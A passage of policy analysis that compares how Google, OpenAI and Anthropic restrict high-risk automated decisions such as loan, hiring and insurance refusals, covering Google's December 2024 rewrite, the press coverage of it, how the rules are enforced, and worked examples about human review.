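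Approvals can also cause harm. The model might grant a loan at a much higher interest rate than the applicant deserves, grant half the amount she needs, or approve a loan she cannot repay. The officer would miss all of these because he sees only refusals. A careful lender would also send him expensive or reduced offers, because the clause covers decisions that materially harm rights, even if the lender calls them approvals.

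### The dropped line on unfair impacts

The 2023 item on content with "unfair or adverse impacts", particularly on protected groups, applied whether or not a decision was automated, even if a human supervised it.

The 2024 text has no direct successor to it. Several of the remaining lines cover part of the same ground:

- The heading on dangerous or illegal activities forbids violations of law, and one of its items forbids content that facilitates them. Together they cover discrimination wherever it is illegal.
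- The item on violating "the rights of others" gives privacy and intellectual property as its main examples, but it is wide enough to include a right to equal treatment.
- The automated-decision clause covers biased decisions if they meet all four conditions.
- The bans on hatred and harassment cover abusive content about a group, but a polite rejection letter is neither.

Most serious discrimination in hiring, housing or lending would probably still breach the policy, because many countries have laws against it. The gap is unfair treatment that the law permits and a human supervises. Suppose a model gives low scores to people from a poor neighbourhood, where the law does not protect them, and an officer approves the refusals. The 2023 item could have applied to this case, but it is hard to find a line in the 2024 text that does, unless the scores also act as a proxy for a protected trait,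 such as ethnicity, and the law recognises that kind of indirect discrimination.

The old item also covered content that "may have" an unfair impact, so Google could have objected to a risky system before it harmed anyone. The heading on illegal activities is less suited to objecting early, since a customer may not have broken any law yet.

The item on unfair or adverse impacts was too broad to enforce as written. Every rejection has an adverse impact on someone, so the wording "unfair *or* adverse" literally covered fair rejections as well. Google may have dropped the item for that reason, or because it thought the other lines were enough. Google's separate policy for its medical models still includes the item, alongside the 2023 wording on automated decisions. A hospital that uses a medical model and another Google model could therefore be subject to both versions of the rule.

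### Whether an exception could excuse an unsupervised decision

The 2024 text ends with a new sentence that allows Google to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or if a use brings the public "substantial benefits" that outweigh its harms. The sentence applies to "these policies", including the automated-decision clause, so Google could use it to excuse a harmful decision that no human supervised.

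The 2023 policy automatically exempted scientific or artistic material from its ban on sexually explicit content. Under the new sentence, Google "may" make an exception, but a customer has no right to one.

The first group of grounds comes from content moderation. Google's *Learn about exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes* applies the same four grounds to material in services such as Drive and Docs. YouTube has a similar system. *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (Naidu, 2025) reports that in December 2025 YouTube expanded its explanation of when it exempts content, including content in the public interest. A moderator can judge whether a violent image belongs to a documentary, but artistic purpose seems irrelevant to a decision to refuse someone a mortgage.

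Science is a more plausible ground for an exception. A university might let a model decide real applications for hardship grants, to compare its choices with a committee's. The students it wrongly refused would lose as much money as if the university had used the model to save on staff. The policy has "or" between scientific considerations and public benefit, so scientific considerations can be enough on their own. PPC Land's *Google updates Prohibited Use Policy for generative AI with clearer guidelines* (2024) reported instead that exceptions apply only when the public benefit outweighs the risks, which would have given these students some protection.

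For most customers who automate decisions, public benefit is the more useful ground. Suppose a flood leaves 200,000 people needing emergency payments, and a state agency without the staff to check suspicious claims has a model refuse those that look fraudulent. Some honest claimants get nothing, but most people receive their money in days instead of months. Google could reasonably decide that the benefits outweigh the harm. But Google mentioned only educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses in its announcement, so it may not have had cases like this in mind.

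The test is also looser than the one Google applied to its own work at the time. In its AI Principles, Google promised to proceed with a technology that posed a material risk of harm only if "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", and to add appropriate safety constraints. The policy requires substantial benefits, but they do not have to exceed the harms by a substantial margin. It also does not require safeguards in return for an exception, so the agency would not have to offer refused claimants a quick appeal.

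Google does not explain how a customer would apply. Li observed in *Google simplifies Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the company "doesn't get more specific than that". The 2023 preview terms at least specified that Google's permission had to be in writing. An agency that expects to rely on the new sentence would be sensible to get written permission before it sends out any refusals, and it would still have to obey the law.

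## How the press reported the rewrite, and whether the rule changed

Google announced the rewrite in a blog post of five short paragraphs. Google said the update introduced no new policies and did not "change how we enforce them". It said it had simplified the language and grouped the forbidden behaviour more sensibly. The post's examples were non-consensual intimate imagery, phishing and malware, and it did not mention automated decisions or human supervision.

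Judging by the examples, the rewrite seemed to change little of substance. The 2023 text already banned phishing and malware by name. It had no separate line on intimate imagery, but its ban on sexually explicit content covered most such images.

Google pointed readers to both versions of the policy, so reporters could compare them. This took some care because Google had moved the automated-decision clause to a different heading and rewritten nearly everything around it. A search of the new text for "automated decisions" would still have found a ban, with the same seven fields as examples. A plain deletion is easier to notice. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), a study of 30 developers' rules, OpenAI reportedly removed a line against "military and warfare" uses from its own policy in January 2024.

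### What readers learned from the coverage

On the day of the announcement, Li listed the policy's four headings in 9to5Google, repeated that there were no new policies, and treated the exceptions as the main news. He did not mention automated decisions.

Search Engine Journal's *Google Refreshes Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also left out automated decisions, although it listed prohibited activities in more detail. Its summary of the first heading covers the first five of eight items, which are child exploitation, extremism, intimate imagery, self-harm and other illegal activities. It omits the last three, on other people's rights, tracking and automated decisions.

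Search Engine Journal also reported that the update clarified the rules "without adding new restrictions". That claim is safer than Google's because it would be true even if Google had loosened the policy.

Ten days after the announcement, PPC Land did mention the clause as one of several restrictions, reporting that the policy required human supervision where AI "could materially impact individual rights". The article referred to a comparison of the two versions but did not compare the old clause with the new one. It also quoted an exemption for sexually explicit content as part of the new policy, though that exemption appears only in the 2023 text.

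TechCrunch reported in its headline that customers could use Google's AI in high-risk domains as long as a human supervised. The headline did not make clear whether Google had allowed this before.

Two newsletters reported that the rule had changed. The day after the announcement, Crowley (2024) wrote in *Google relaxes AI usage rules* that Google's AI previously could not make high-risk automated decisions and that customers could now use it to make them under supervision. Morning AI's *Google Eases Restrictions on AI Usage in Latest Policy Shift* gave the same account. Both also make the same points about bias, accountability, rival developers and regulators, so they may share a source and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

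Unlike the other reports, both newsletters pointed out that the old clause made no exception for supervised decisions. But they also added things that Google had not written. Crowley wrote that Google "feels" supervision will reduce bias and make people accountable for decisions. These are sensible reasons for the condition, but Google gave no reasons for it in the policy or the announcement. Morning AI said that oversight had to continue "throughout the process", but the clause does not specify when anyone must supervise.

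Neither newsletter mentioned that the rule applies only to decisions that materially harm someone's rights. Readers would have thought that every automated decision in these fields, even a mortgage approval, needed human supervision. Although the newsletters called the change a relaxation, they understated how much the new text allows.

The most serious error appeared on AiNews.com. In *Google Updates Generative AI Policy, Adds Nuanced Exceptions*, Shapiro compared the two versions but quoted the new clause as the wording of March 2023. She therefore found "consistency" on automated decisions and concluded that only the exceptions were new. Google had used similar words in 2023, but in its preview terms for Google Cloud, not in this policy.

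Shapiro also misquotes the new policy. The quotation includes journalistic uses among the exceptions, which Google mentioned in its announcement but not in the policy. According to an editor's note, ChatGPT helped with the research and writing. It may have supplied the false quotation, but a person could also have mistakenly attributed the announcement's wording to the policy.

Mistakes about the policy continued after the news coverage. In May 2026, ConductAtlas, a commercial service that tracks companies' terms, had a page on an "automated pipeline limitation" in Google's policy. The service rated the provision as high severity and offered the page as a reference suitable for legal filings. The policy does not mention pipelines, though the label may be a loose name for the automated-decision clause. Google's own text is the safer source for a legal filing.

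### Whether the words changed

Whether Google relaxed the rule depends partly on what the 2023 text meant. It may have been a flat ban, a ban on decisions made without a human, or a ban only on deceptive decisions. The table shows how the rewrite changed a bank's position under each reading. It covers cases where a refusal materially harms the applicant's rights, the bank deceives no one, and the officer properly considers each file.

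| If the 2023 text was | Model approves a loan alone | Model refuses a loan alone | Officer decides after a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flat ban | Newly allowed | Still forbidden | Newly allowed if the recommendation largely determined the result |
| A ban only without a human | Newly allowed | Still forbidden | Still allowed |
| A ban only on deception | Still allowed | Newly forbidden | Still allowed |

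However the old clause is read, the rewrite changed what the rule allows in at least one case. If the old clause covered only deception, Google made the rule stricter. Under the other two readings, which are more plausible, Google made it looser.

Google's statement is the most direct evidence for calling the rewrite a clarification, and the company presumably knew what it had meant in 2023. But Google did not claim that the policy's effect was unchanged, and a company can narrow a ban without introducing a new policy. Google also said in the same post that it had added exceptions, so by its own account some previously forbidden uses could now be allowed.

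The view that the rewrite only clarified the rule is best supported for supervised decisions. If "automated" already meant "without a human", the new words about supervision largely stated an exception that customers had already been using. Google's work on Nevada's appeals system supports this reading. The newsletters' main claim, that Google had banned supervised decisions and now allowed them, is true only if the 2023 ban applied even when a human supervised the decision.

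The harm condition is harder to explain as a clarification. The 2023 clause covered automated decisions "in domains that affect" people's rights or well-being, so it covered a loan approval because finance was such a domain. Google might argue that "affect" already implied harm, as in "families affected by a flood", but the clause used the word to describe domains, not decisions. Google also wrote "unfair or adverse impacts" elsewhere in the same document, so it knew how to limit a rule to bad effects.

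Removing the item on unfair or adverse impacts also made the policy as a whole looser, whatever Google's reason, because nothing in the 2024 text fully replaces it.

Google has also kept the 2023 wording in its policy for medical models. If the new clause were just a clearer version of the old rule, Google would have had a good reason to use it there too. The company may have neglected to update the medical policy, or it may want a stricter rule for medical models, in which case it too regards the old wording as stricter.

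Overall, the newsletters were more accurate in calling the rewrite a relaxation than Google was in calling it a simplification. But the newsletters missed the harm condition, which is the easiest loosening to demonstrate.

### Whether enforcement changed

Google's claim about enforcement may be accurate, because there may have been very little enforcement to change. According to Klyman, Google disclosed taking no enforcement actions under the policy. He draws on transparency reports from 14 developers, compiled in May 2024, when the 2023 text was more than a year old.

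The disclosure is surprising because the policy also covers phishing and child abuse material, and people misuse popular chatbots all the time. Google may have been counting narrowly, perhaps by treating account suspensions as enforcement of its general terms. Even so, the disclosure suggests that Google was not punishing customers for automated decisions. It does not show whether Google ever raised the clause privately with a customer or turned down a project because of it.

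Other developers were not very open about enforcement either. Ten of the 14 disclosed some general details, eight said whether users could appeal, and seven said whether they gave users a justification. The same exercise a year earlier covered ten developers, and three of them disclosed how they enforced their policies.

Klyman suggests that some developers may choose not to enforce their rules in risky areas where a use could be beneficial, which makes a strict policy milder in practice. His examples are robotics and services for people who use drugs, but the same reasoning would apply to a faster benefits system. He also suggests that some firms may publish these policies as public relations, since a policy costs nothing if the firm does not invest in enforcing it.

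The automated-decision clause is also hard to enforce. Google says on its enforcement help page that it uses automated systems and human reviewers to detect misuse. Its examples include fraud, privacy violations and attempts to get around safety protections, but not automated decisions about people. The first example repeats the heading that now contains the clause, so Google may consider such decisions covered. But while suspicious prompts can reveal a phishing campaign, a prompt asking a model to assess a loan application looks the same whether or not a loan officer reads the answer.

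If Google never enforced the clause, a bank that ignored the old wording faced the same practical risk from Google before and after 17 December 2024. The old wording may still have had an effect, because many companies obey contracts that nobody checks.

### What a cautious customer could do

Klyman argues that use policies are more likely to restrain companies, which are legally risk-averse, than ordinary individuals. In his April 2024 blog post, also titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, he argues that restrictions in model licences can deter people from a use even without enforcement, because most users are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule. He does not measure this effect, but it is plausible in a company with a legal department.

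Suppose an insurer's lawyer had to decide in mid-2024 whether the company could use a Google model to recommend which claims to refuse, with an employee making the final decision. The clause named insurance and made no exception for human review. She might have thought the word "automated" put the plan outside the clause, but she could not have been sure, and a breach could have left the insurer paying for legal claims against Google. She could reasonably have advised the insurer to ask Google for written permission or choose another supplier.

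By January 2025 she could have approved the same plan with much less worry, as long as the employee had the time and authority to overrule the model. Her advice could have changed even if Google enforced the policy as before. But if she had relied on Search Engine Journal's summary, she would not have known to reread the clause.

This kind of caution may also have given Google a commercial reason to rewrite the clause. Klyman notes that restrictions can lose a developer business, because a client's lawyers may recommend a model without them. There is no direct evidence that this was Google's motive, and a desire to make an awkward document easier to read would explain much of the rewrite equally well.

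The rewrite probably mattered less to customers with strong bargaining power, who may have negotiated their own terms. Klyman warns that such contracts can mislead regulators and the public, who see only the published policy and may assume it applies to everyone.

The other group had already assigned human reviewers and gone ahead under the 2023 text. For them, the new wording mostly reduced the risk that someone would interpret the old clause as prohibiting their projects. Nevada's agency is the clearest case, and those who see the rewrite as a clarification can fairly cite it as a sign that the old wording did not stop such projects.

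But the projects that became public are a skewed sample, because they come from organisations whose lawyers accepted a permissive reading, negotiated different terms or never considered the clause. A company that dropped a plan in 2023 because its lawyers read the clause literally had no reason to announce it, so the known cases probably understate how many customers the old wording deterred.

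## Rival developers' rules, December 2024 to 2026

In 2024, a company that found Google's 2023 text too risky would have found a similar ban at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, already allowed high-risk decisions if a qualified professional reviewed them and the business disclosed that it used AI. By late 2026, all three developers allowed most automated decisions in these fields as long as a person took part. Their rules still differed on who that person should be, and only Anthropic required the business to tell the affected person about the AI.

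### The rules when Google rewrote its policy

The OpenAI usage policy in force in December 2024 dated from 10 January of that year, according to the changelog in *Usage policies* (2026). OpenAI prohibited high-stakes automated decisions in fields such as credit, employment, housing, education and insurance, as TechCrunch noted when covering Google's rewrite. OpenAI made no exception for human review, so its customers, like Google's, could not be sure whether "automated" covered decisions that a person reviewed. The word "high-stakes" did exclude trivial cases, such as a model choosing a time for a flat viewing.

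In *Updating our Usage Policy*, Anthropic announced extra safety measures for organisations that used its models in "high-risk use cases", including healthcare decisions and legal guidance. The measures were part of its *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June. Anthropic said it added them because some decisions have significant consequences for individuals "and require specialized expertise". This explains why it asked for a qualified reviewer. Google has never explained why it asks for human involvement.

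Google's rewrite therefore moved it away from OpenAI's position and towards Anthropic's, but without the qualified reviewer or the disclosure.

Other developers' rules varied widely. Klyman's 2024 survey found 127 distinct restrictions across 30 developers' policies, so a business that switched models could gain or lose a restriction without noticing. In the 2024 editions, Amazon Web Services required customers who used its AI services to make consequential decisions to assess the risks and provide appropriate human oversight. Microsoft's code of conduct prohibited consequential decisions about individuals without appropriate human oversight. Both companies used the word "appropriate", which Google had included in its 2023 preview terms and later left out. Meta's use policy for its Llama models prohibited discrimination and other unlawful or harmful conduct in employment, credit and housing,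 but had no rule about human review. Meta could hardly have checked compliance with such a rule, because anyone can download Llama and run it privately.

### OpenAI's change of October 2025

Ten months after Google, OpenAI adopted a similar rule. The 29 October edition of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". It listed 13 areas, including nearly all of Google's and others such as education, migration, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

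OpenAI's changelog describes the October 2025 update as "a universal set of policies across OpenAI products and services". Like Google, OpenAI did not present this change as a loosening of the rule. As in Google's case, whether the rule became looser depends on whether "automated" had already meant "without a human".

OpenAI's condition is somewhat stricter than Google's, because "review" suggests that someone looks at the decision itself. An engineer who watches a system's refusal rate might be supervising it, but it would be odd to say that she had reviewed anyone's loan application. OpenAI does not specify when the review must happen, how thorough it must be, or who must do it.

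The same edition had a much stricter rule on advice. It prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The law firm Baker Donelson noted in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that this mirrored changes Anthropic had announced that August. A company whose chatbot advises a claimant on appealing against a benefits refusal must therefore involve a licensed professional, while the agency that uses the same model to refuse her benefits only has to involve a human. One possible explanation for the difference is that licensing laws already cover advice, whereas employers don't need a licence to reject job applicants.

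### OpenAI's edition of November 2026

OpenAI revised the clause again on 21 October 2026, effective 20 November. The news site Infobae reported in *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) that the update set stricter requirements for high-risk uses. OpenAI wrote in its changelog that it had "clarified" the requirements. Infobae's description seems more accurate, because the new clause is wider in two ways.

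It now covers high-stakes "actions", which include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps, so it applies to AI agents that act for their users. Suppose someone asks an agent to fill in and submit her application for housing benefit. The agent makes no decision about her, but she could lose the benefit if it makes a mistake on the form. A human therefore has to review the form before the agent submits it, though presumably she could do that herself. Google's clause covers only decisions, so it would not apply to the agent's mistake.

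OpenAI's clause also specifies more fully what must be at stake. It applies to anything that would "materially affect" someone's rights or safety, their use of essential services, or "other consequential interests". The last phrase covers an applicant's interest in a flat, so a landlord can't avoid the clause by reading "rights" narrowly, as Google's wording allows.

"Affect" also covers good outcomes. A model that approves a mortgage without review materially affects the applicant's finances, so the lender appears to breach OpenAI's rule, while Google permits the approval because it harms no one. OpenAI may not have intended this, since the clause begins with bans on manipulating people and interfering with their rights, which suggests it is aimed at harm. A lender could also argue that a routine approval isn't "high-stakes", but a cautious lawyer would not rely on that for a mortgage.

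The list has hardly changed. It has 12 entries instead of 13 because OpenAI merged national security and law enforcement into one entry and added intelligence to it. The words "in areas such as" make clear that the entries are examples.

### Anthropic's limit to consumer-facing uses

The next major edition of Anthropic's usage policy took effect on 15 September 2025. The Italian site Punto Informatico, in *Anthropic non permette di sviluppare armi con Claude*, listed the policy's high-risk fields as law, health, insurance, finance, employment, academic testing and journalism. Anthropic said in its announcement, *Usage Policy update*, that it was clarifying that the high-risk requirements applied when model outputs were "consumer-facing, and not for business to business interactions".

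This limit is easy to apply to a chatbot that gives tax advice but much harder to apply to a decision. Suppose a software company builds a hiring tool on Claude and sells it to employers. The tool ranks applicants, and only the employer sees the ranking. The employer could have argued that the requirements did not apply because this was an interaction between businesses, even though the ranking determined who got an interview. A rejection letter written by the model would arguably be an output that reaches a consumer, but the applicant's protection should not depend on whether the model or a clerk writes the letter.

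Anthropic may have been right that this was a clarification. One archived edition of its policy, possibly older, required business customers to have a qualified professional review content "provided to your consumers". ConductAtlas also describes an archived version in which professionals must review advice before it reaches end consumers. Both wordings fit advice better than decisions, so Anthropic probably wrote the requirements mainly with advice in mind.

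Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which replaced this edition on 12 November 2026, does not contain the consumer-facing limit. The requirements now apply to anyone who uses Claude for a "High-risk AI Recommendation", which means a recommendation in any of 11 areas, and the policy describes the decisions each area includes. Employment, for instance, includes setting shifts and pay as well as screening, ranking, advancing and rejecting candidates, so the hiring tool is covered regardless of who sees the ranking.

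The policy still gives business customers some relief because it excludes operations that do not "advise or decide about a specific individual". For example, an analyst who uses Claude to assess a company's accounts does not need a qualified reviewer. Underwriting is on the list, but the exclusion would probably cover Hiscox's terrorism quotes to businesses.

In *2026 Usage Policy update*, Anthropic said that most of its changes, including those to the high-risk requirements, clarified existing rules. For the hiring tool, the high-risk changes look more like an extension of those rules. Lawyers at Marks & Clerk wrote in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) that Anthropic "now requires" human oversight and transparency where Claude may influence someone's health, finances or legal rights. Anthropic had required both in some form since at least 2024, so the main change is that the requirements cover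 more decisions. The word "influence" is also too broad, because Anthropic exempts a good deal of background work.

Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that journalism is no longer on the high-risk list. It fitted poorly with the other fields, since a news article rarely decides anything about its reader. The 2026 edition includes public benefits, housing and immigration status, none of which appeared in Punto Informatico's summary a year earlier, though that short news report may have left some fields out.

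### The three developers' texts

The table compares the editions in force in December 2024 with later ones.

| Developer | Date of text | Fields named | Ban or condition | Who must review | Disclosure to the affected person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 17 December 2024 | Seven, including insurance | Ban on materially harmful decisions, unless a human supervises | Any human | Not required |
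| OpenAI | 10 January 2024 | Credit, employment, housing, education, insurance and others | Ban | No exception for review | Not required |
| OpenAI | 29 October 2025 | 13, including insurance | Ban, unless a human reviews | Any human | Not required |
| OpenAI | 21 October 2026, effective 20 November | 12 as examples, including insurance | Ban on high-stakes actions, unless a human reviews | Any human | Not required |
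| Anthropic | 6 June 2024 | Law, healthcare, insurance and others | Condition | A qualified professional | Required |
| Anthropic | 15 September 2025 | Law, health, insurance, finance, employment, academic testing, journalism | Condition on consumer-facing uses | A qualified professional | Required |
| Anthropic | 12 November 2026 | 11 areas, including insurance | Condition, with some favourable decisions exempt from review | A qualified person who can change the result | Required |

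Whether a rule is worded as a ban or a condition matters less than it seems, because "you may not do this without a human" and "you may do this if a human reviews it" forbid and allow the same things. The differences in the reviewer and disclosure columns matter more to a business, as does which decisions need a human at all.

#### The reviewer

Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with "the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field", plus a licence where the law requires one. Experience is enough, so a claims handler who learned the work on the job qualifies. The person must review the recommendation "meaningfully" before the business acts on it and must have authority to change it. They also remain responsible for the result.

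These requirements specify who supervises, when, and with what authority, all of which Google left open. They also largely settle how much the supervisor must review, which Google left open too. The employer whose recruiter checked only 40 of a model's 800 rejections could reasonably argue that it complied with Google's clause. Under Anthropic's policy, it would be in breach for each of the other 760, because every rejection must be reviewed before it takes effect.

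Anthropic does not say how long a meaningful review takes. A recruiter with the training and the authority could spend five seconds on each of 800 applications, and the employer could claim that she reviewed them all. But the word "meaningful" gives Anthropic grounds to object, much as "appropriate" would have given Google.

#### Notice to the affected person

Anthropic requires that anyone who receives advice or is the subject of a decision be "clearly told" that AI was used to produce the recommendation behind it, though the business does not have to name Claude. Google and OpenAI have no such rule for decisions about people, although the law may require notice in some places.

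Under Anthropic's terms, Nevada could keep its workflow for unemployment appeals, because an experienced appeals referee would count as a qualified reviewer. But the state would have to tell each claimant that a model had helped produce the ruling. That would address part of Senator Neal's complaint, that people do not know what is happening to their appeals, though it would not let claimants refuse the use of the model.

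The standard rules might not apply to an agency in Nevada's position. Anthropic says it may agree to tailored restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI can also approve individual exceptions after considering the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. Google's sentence on exceptions does not mention safeguards.

#### Decisions that need no human

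Google exempts every decision that does no material harm. Anthropic exempts only four kinds of decision, and only if they are wholly favourable: paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit.

Loans are not among them. Google allows the lender in the earlier example to have an officer read only the 300 of the 1,000 applications that its model marks for refusal. Under Anthropic's policy, and probably under OpenAI's, the officer would have to read all 1,000, which takes about 83 hours instead of 25. Anthropic does not explain why it treats a loan differently from an insurance payment, but the obvious reason is that a loan has to be repaid, so an approval can hurt someone who cannot afford it.

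At the other extreme, Anthropic prohibits customers from making or suggesting criminal justice decisions with its models, such as whom to charge or release early, even with human review. OpenAI requires prior approval for law enforcement uses and human judgement in high-stakes ones. Google's clause would allow a model to recommend refusing parole if a human supervised the decision, though other laws and terms might not.

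### One refused insurance claim

Suppose a woman claims $18,000 from her home insurer after a pipe floods her kitchen. The insurer uses a model to analyze her policy, photographs and the plumber's report. The model concludes that the pipe had been leaking for months and recommends refusing the claim because her policy excludes gradual damage. All three developers name insurance in their rules, so whether this use is allowed depends on what the insurer does next.

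If the insurer's software emails the refusal and nobody reads the file, the insurer breaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, whether or not the woman's claim was good. It almost certainly breaches Google's as well, but there it could argue that the refusal did not harm her rights. That would be true if the pipe had leaked for months, because she was not entitled to the money. If the pipe burst suddenly, she had a contractual right to $18,000 and lost it. The insurer cannot know which happened unless someone checks the model's work, so it would be reckless to rely on this argument in advance.

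An insurer's software might send a refusal, with an employee reviewing the file only if the claimant appeals. Anthropic's policy forbids this because it requires review before the insurer acts. Google's and OpenAI's clauses leave it unclear whether this is allowed, although OpenAI's phrase "automation without human review" fits the case of a claimant who never appeals fairly well.

The insurer might instead hire a temporary worker with no insurance training, who spends 20 seconds on each recommendation and accepts them all. The insurer can then tell Google that a human supervised the refusal and tell OpenAI that a human reviewed it. These arguments are unattractive, but Google and OpenAI have written nothing that clearly defeats them. Anthropic's rules clearly do, because the worker isn't qualified and 20 seconds is hardly enough for a meaningful review of a plumber's report.

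All three developers accept the refusal if an experienced adjuster reads the report, rings the plumber and agrees with the model. The only remaining difference is that a customer of Anthropic must tell the woman in the letter that AI was involved, which might prompt her to ask whether the model misread the report. The benefit could be small, because one standard line at the bottom of every letter might be enough to comply, and people soon stop reading those. Anthropic's policy also gives her no right to an explanation or an appeal.

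#### Paying the claim

Now suppose the model approves the claim and the insurer pays all $18,000 without human review. Google's and Anthropic's rules allow this. OpenAI's wording seems to forbid it, since $18,000 materially affects her finances, unless paying a valid claim does not count as high-stakes.

For a large insurer, this matters more than any of the refusals. If a model would pay 800 of 1,000 claims in full and each review takes ten minutes, staff would spend about 33 hours reviewing only the other 200 claims, but about 167 hours reviewing all 1,000. On this point, the rule that looks closest to Google's takes the most staff time of the three to follow, and people with valid claims would wait longer to be paid.

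A payment of $11,000 is a harder case. Anthropic says that a reduced amount is not "wholly favorable", so a qualified person must review it. Google's clause would probably also apply, since a shortfall of $7,000 is material if she was owed the full amount, but the insurer could call the decision an approval and might avoid scrutiny.

#### Ways around Anthropic's requirements

Anthropic's policy is the most detailed, but its requirements do not cover internal summaries or analysis, as long as these are not the recommendation itself. The insurer could ask Claude to summarize the file and leave the decision to an employee. If the summary says that the corrosion is "consistent with a long-term leak", the employee will probably refuse the claim, even though Claude made no recommendation. The exclusion is still sensible, because without it an insurer would need a qualified reviewer and a disclosure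 for almost every document a model processed.

The policy also excludes fixed rules that a model applies without judgement, such as refusing every claim that arrives more than a year after the damage. But if Claude works out the date of the damage from a plumber's handwriting and photographs of mould, it is exercising judgement.

If an insurer checks for fraud by having the model rate how honest the woman seems, it may breach other parts of the rivals' policies. OpenAI prohibits evaluating people on their social behaviour or personal traits, even with human review. Anthropic prohibits scoring people's trustworthiness without notification or consent, but allows fraud detection that people have agreed to. An insurer could include that agreement in its insurance policy documents. Google's automated-decision clause treats a fraud score like any other input to a decision.

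If a restaurant company owns the kitchen, Google's and Anthropic's requirements probably don't apply, because both concern individuals. OpenAI's clause refers to "a person's" interests. Lawyers sometimes use "person" to include companies, but the examples in the clause suggest that OpenAI meant human beings.

None of the developers could easily find out which of these arrangements the insurer had chosen. Anthropic says its safeguards team monitors use and can warn, limit or suspend a customer, and OpenAI can withdraw access, subject to appeal. But the adjuster does her work after the model has produced its output, often in the insurer's own software. Marks & Clerk also asked how Anthropic's staff would enforce the new terms. Disclosure is the easiest requirement for an outsider to check because the claimant has the letter, though she would first need some other reason to suspect that the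 insurer had used a model on her file.

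## Google's narrower terms and its enforcement, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their rules since December 2024, but Google has not changed its policy. On 10 September 2026, Google still gave 17 December 2024 as the date of the last change. ConductAtlas had recorded no later change when it last captured the page on 21 October. The automated-decision clause was therefore still in force in late 2026, and Google had not defined human supervision.

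Google has repeatedly revised the terms that accompany the policy. Google Cloud lists more than 20 updates to its Service Specific Terms between February 2025 and July 2026. Google also revised its general terms, and Gulf News' *New Google update* lists rules against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety limits, among the main changes. A customer who reads only the policy will miss several terms that forbid what the clause allows or make the customer responsible for it.

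### Clinical use on Google Cloud

On Google Cloud, a model may not recommend treatments, even if a doctor checks them. In section 20(e) of the Service Specific Terms, Google prohibits customers from using its generative AI services "for clinical purposes" or as a substitute for professional medical advice. It also prohibits any use that a regulatory authority oversees or has to approve. Readers of the policy or the press coverage could conclude that a doctor's review is enough, because the clause names healthcare as a high-risk domain.

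Section 20(e) has no exception for human supervision, so a doctor's review makes no difference. The clause on high-risk automated decisions cannot override Section 20(e) either, because it is a conditional ban, and a use it doesn't prohibit can still be prohibited by another term.

Google does not define "clinical purposes", but it exempts scheduling, other administrative tasks and non-clinical research. It can be hard to tell whether a use is clinical or exempt. A hospital that uses a model to send out appointment letters is using it for scheduling. A model that decides which patients on a waiting list need surgery soonest also produces a schedule, but that schedule depends on a medical judgement.

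Health insurance is an even harder case. Suppose a model recommends refusing to pay for a knee scan because the patient should try physiotherapy first, and a claims handler agrees. The insurer would call this claims administration, but the patient could fairly reply that the reason is medical. The clause allows the refusal if the handler's work counts as supervision, but section 20(e) may forbid it regardless of who reviews it.

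Read literally, the part about regulators could exclude many of the companies for which the clause matters most, because regulators also oversee bank lending and the handling of insurance claims. Google is very unlikely to mean that, since the heading of section 20(e) is "Healthcare Restrictions" and Google Cloud publicly announced its work with Hiscox, a regulated insurer. But many contracts provide that headings do not affect the meaning, so a cautious bank might ask Google to confirm the narrower reading in writing.

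The ban on clinical use very probably applied when Google rewrote the policy in December 2024. Google Cloud's preview terms of September 2023 contained a nearly identical ban, except that they prohibited providing any medical advice, while the current terms prohibit using a model as a substitute for professional medical advice. Google Cloud lists an update to its generative AI terms on 30 September 2024. The next relevant changes, on 8 April 2025, concerned agents and a web search feature.

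The rewrite relaxed the rules for hospitals on Google Cloud much less than its wording suggests. With human supervision, hospitals could use a model to screen job applicants or decide who qualifies for a payment plan, but not to help choose a treatment.

### Minors, web searches and other companies' models

Other sections restrict automated decisions less directly. Under section 20(d), customers may not build generative AI into a website or application that people under 18 are likely to use. Many university applicants are 17, so a university that put a model inside its application website would risk a breach, even if staff reviewed every rejection. A separate tool that only admissions staff can open would probably be allowed.

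Google sells a feature called Grounding with Google Search, which lets a model base its answers on search results. A letting agent might want to use it to look up prospective tenants. Under Google's terms, the customer may show the answers only to the person who typed the request, and may not "analyze" or otherwise learn from them. An employee could ask about an applicant and read the answer, but software that converted the answers into scores and rejected the lowest-scoring applicants would probably break these terms, even if a person supervised it.

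Customers can also run other companies' models on Google's platform under separate terms. Google Cloud says that Anthropic's commercial terms, or another agreement with Anthropic, govern the use of Claude there. Those terms would normally include Anthropic's usage policy, so an employer that switched to Claude on Google Cloud could face stricter rules on human review.

In Section 20(b), which forbids nothing, Google warns that its generative AI may be inaccurate and is not designed to meet customers' "regulatory, legal, or other obligations". A lender cannot treat satisfying the clause as a sign that its loan decisions are lawful.

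### Agents that carry out the decision

On 8 April 2025, Google added terms for AI agents, which can carry out a decision as well as recommend one. An insurer's agent might read a claim, conclude that the damage is too old, mark the claim as refused and email the claimant.

Under section 20(n), Google makes the customer solely responsible for an agent's actions, supervised or not, for deciding whether the agent suits the task, and for the data and systems it can reach. If the agent works inside another company's claims software, Google also disclaims all liability for that software.

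The customer is responsible for supervising an agent in live use to avoid "any potential harm". This could be a duty to supervise, which would be much wider than the automated-decision clause because it would apply in every field and to minor harms. It could also mean only that the customer takes the blame if it does not supervise the agent. The second reading seems more likely because Google's own definition includes autonomous agents. Even then, an insurer that let its agent refuse claims on its own would breach the policy if the refusals materially harmed claimants' rights.

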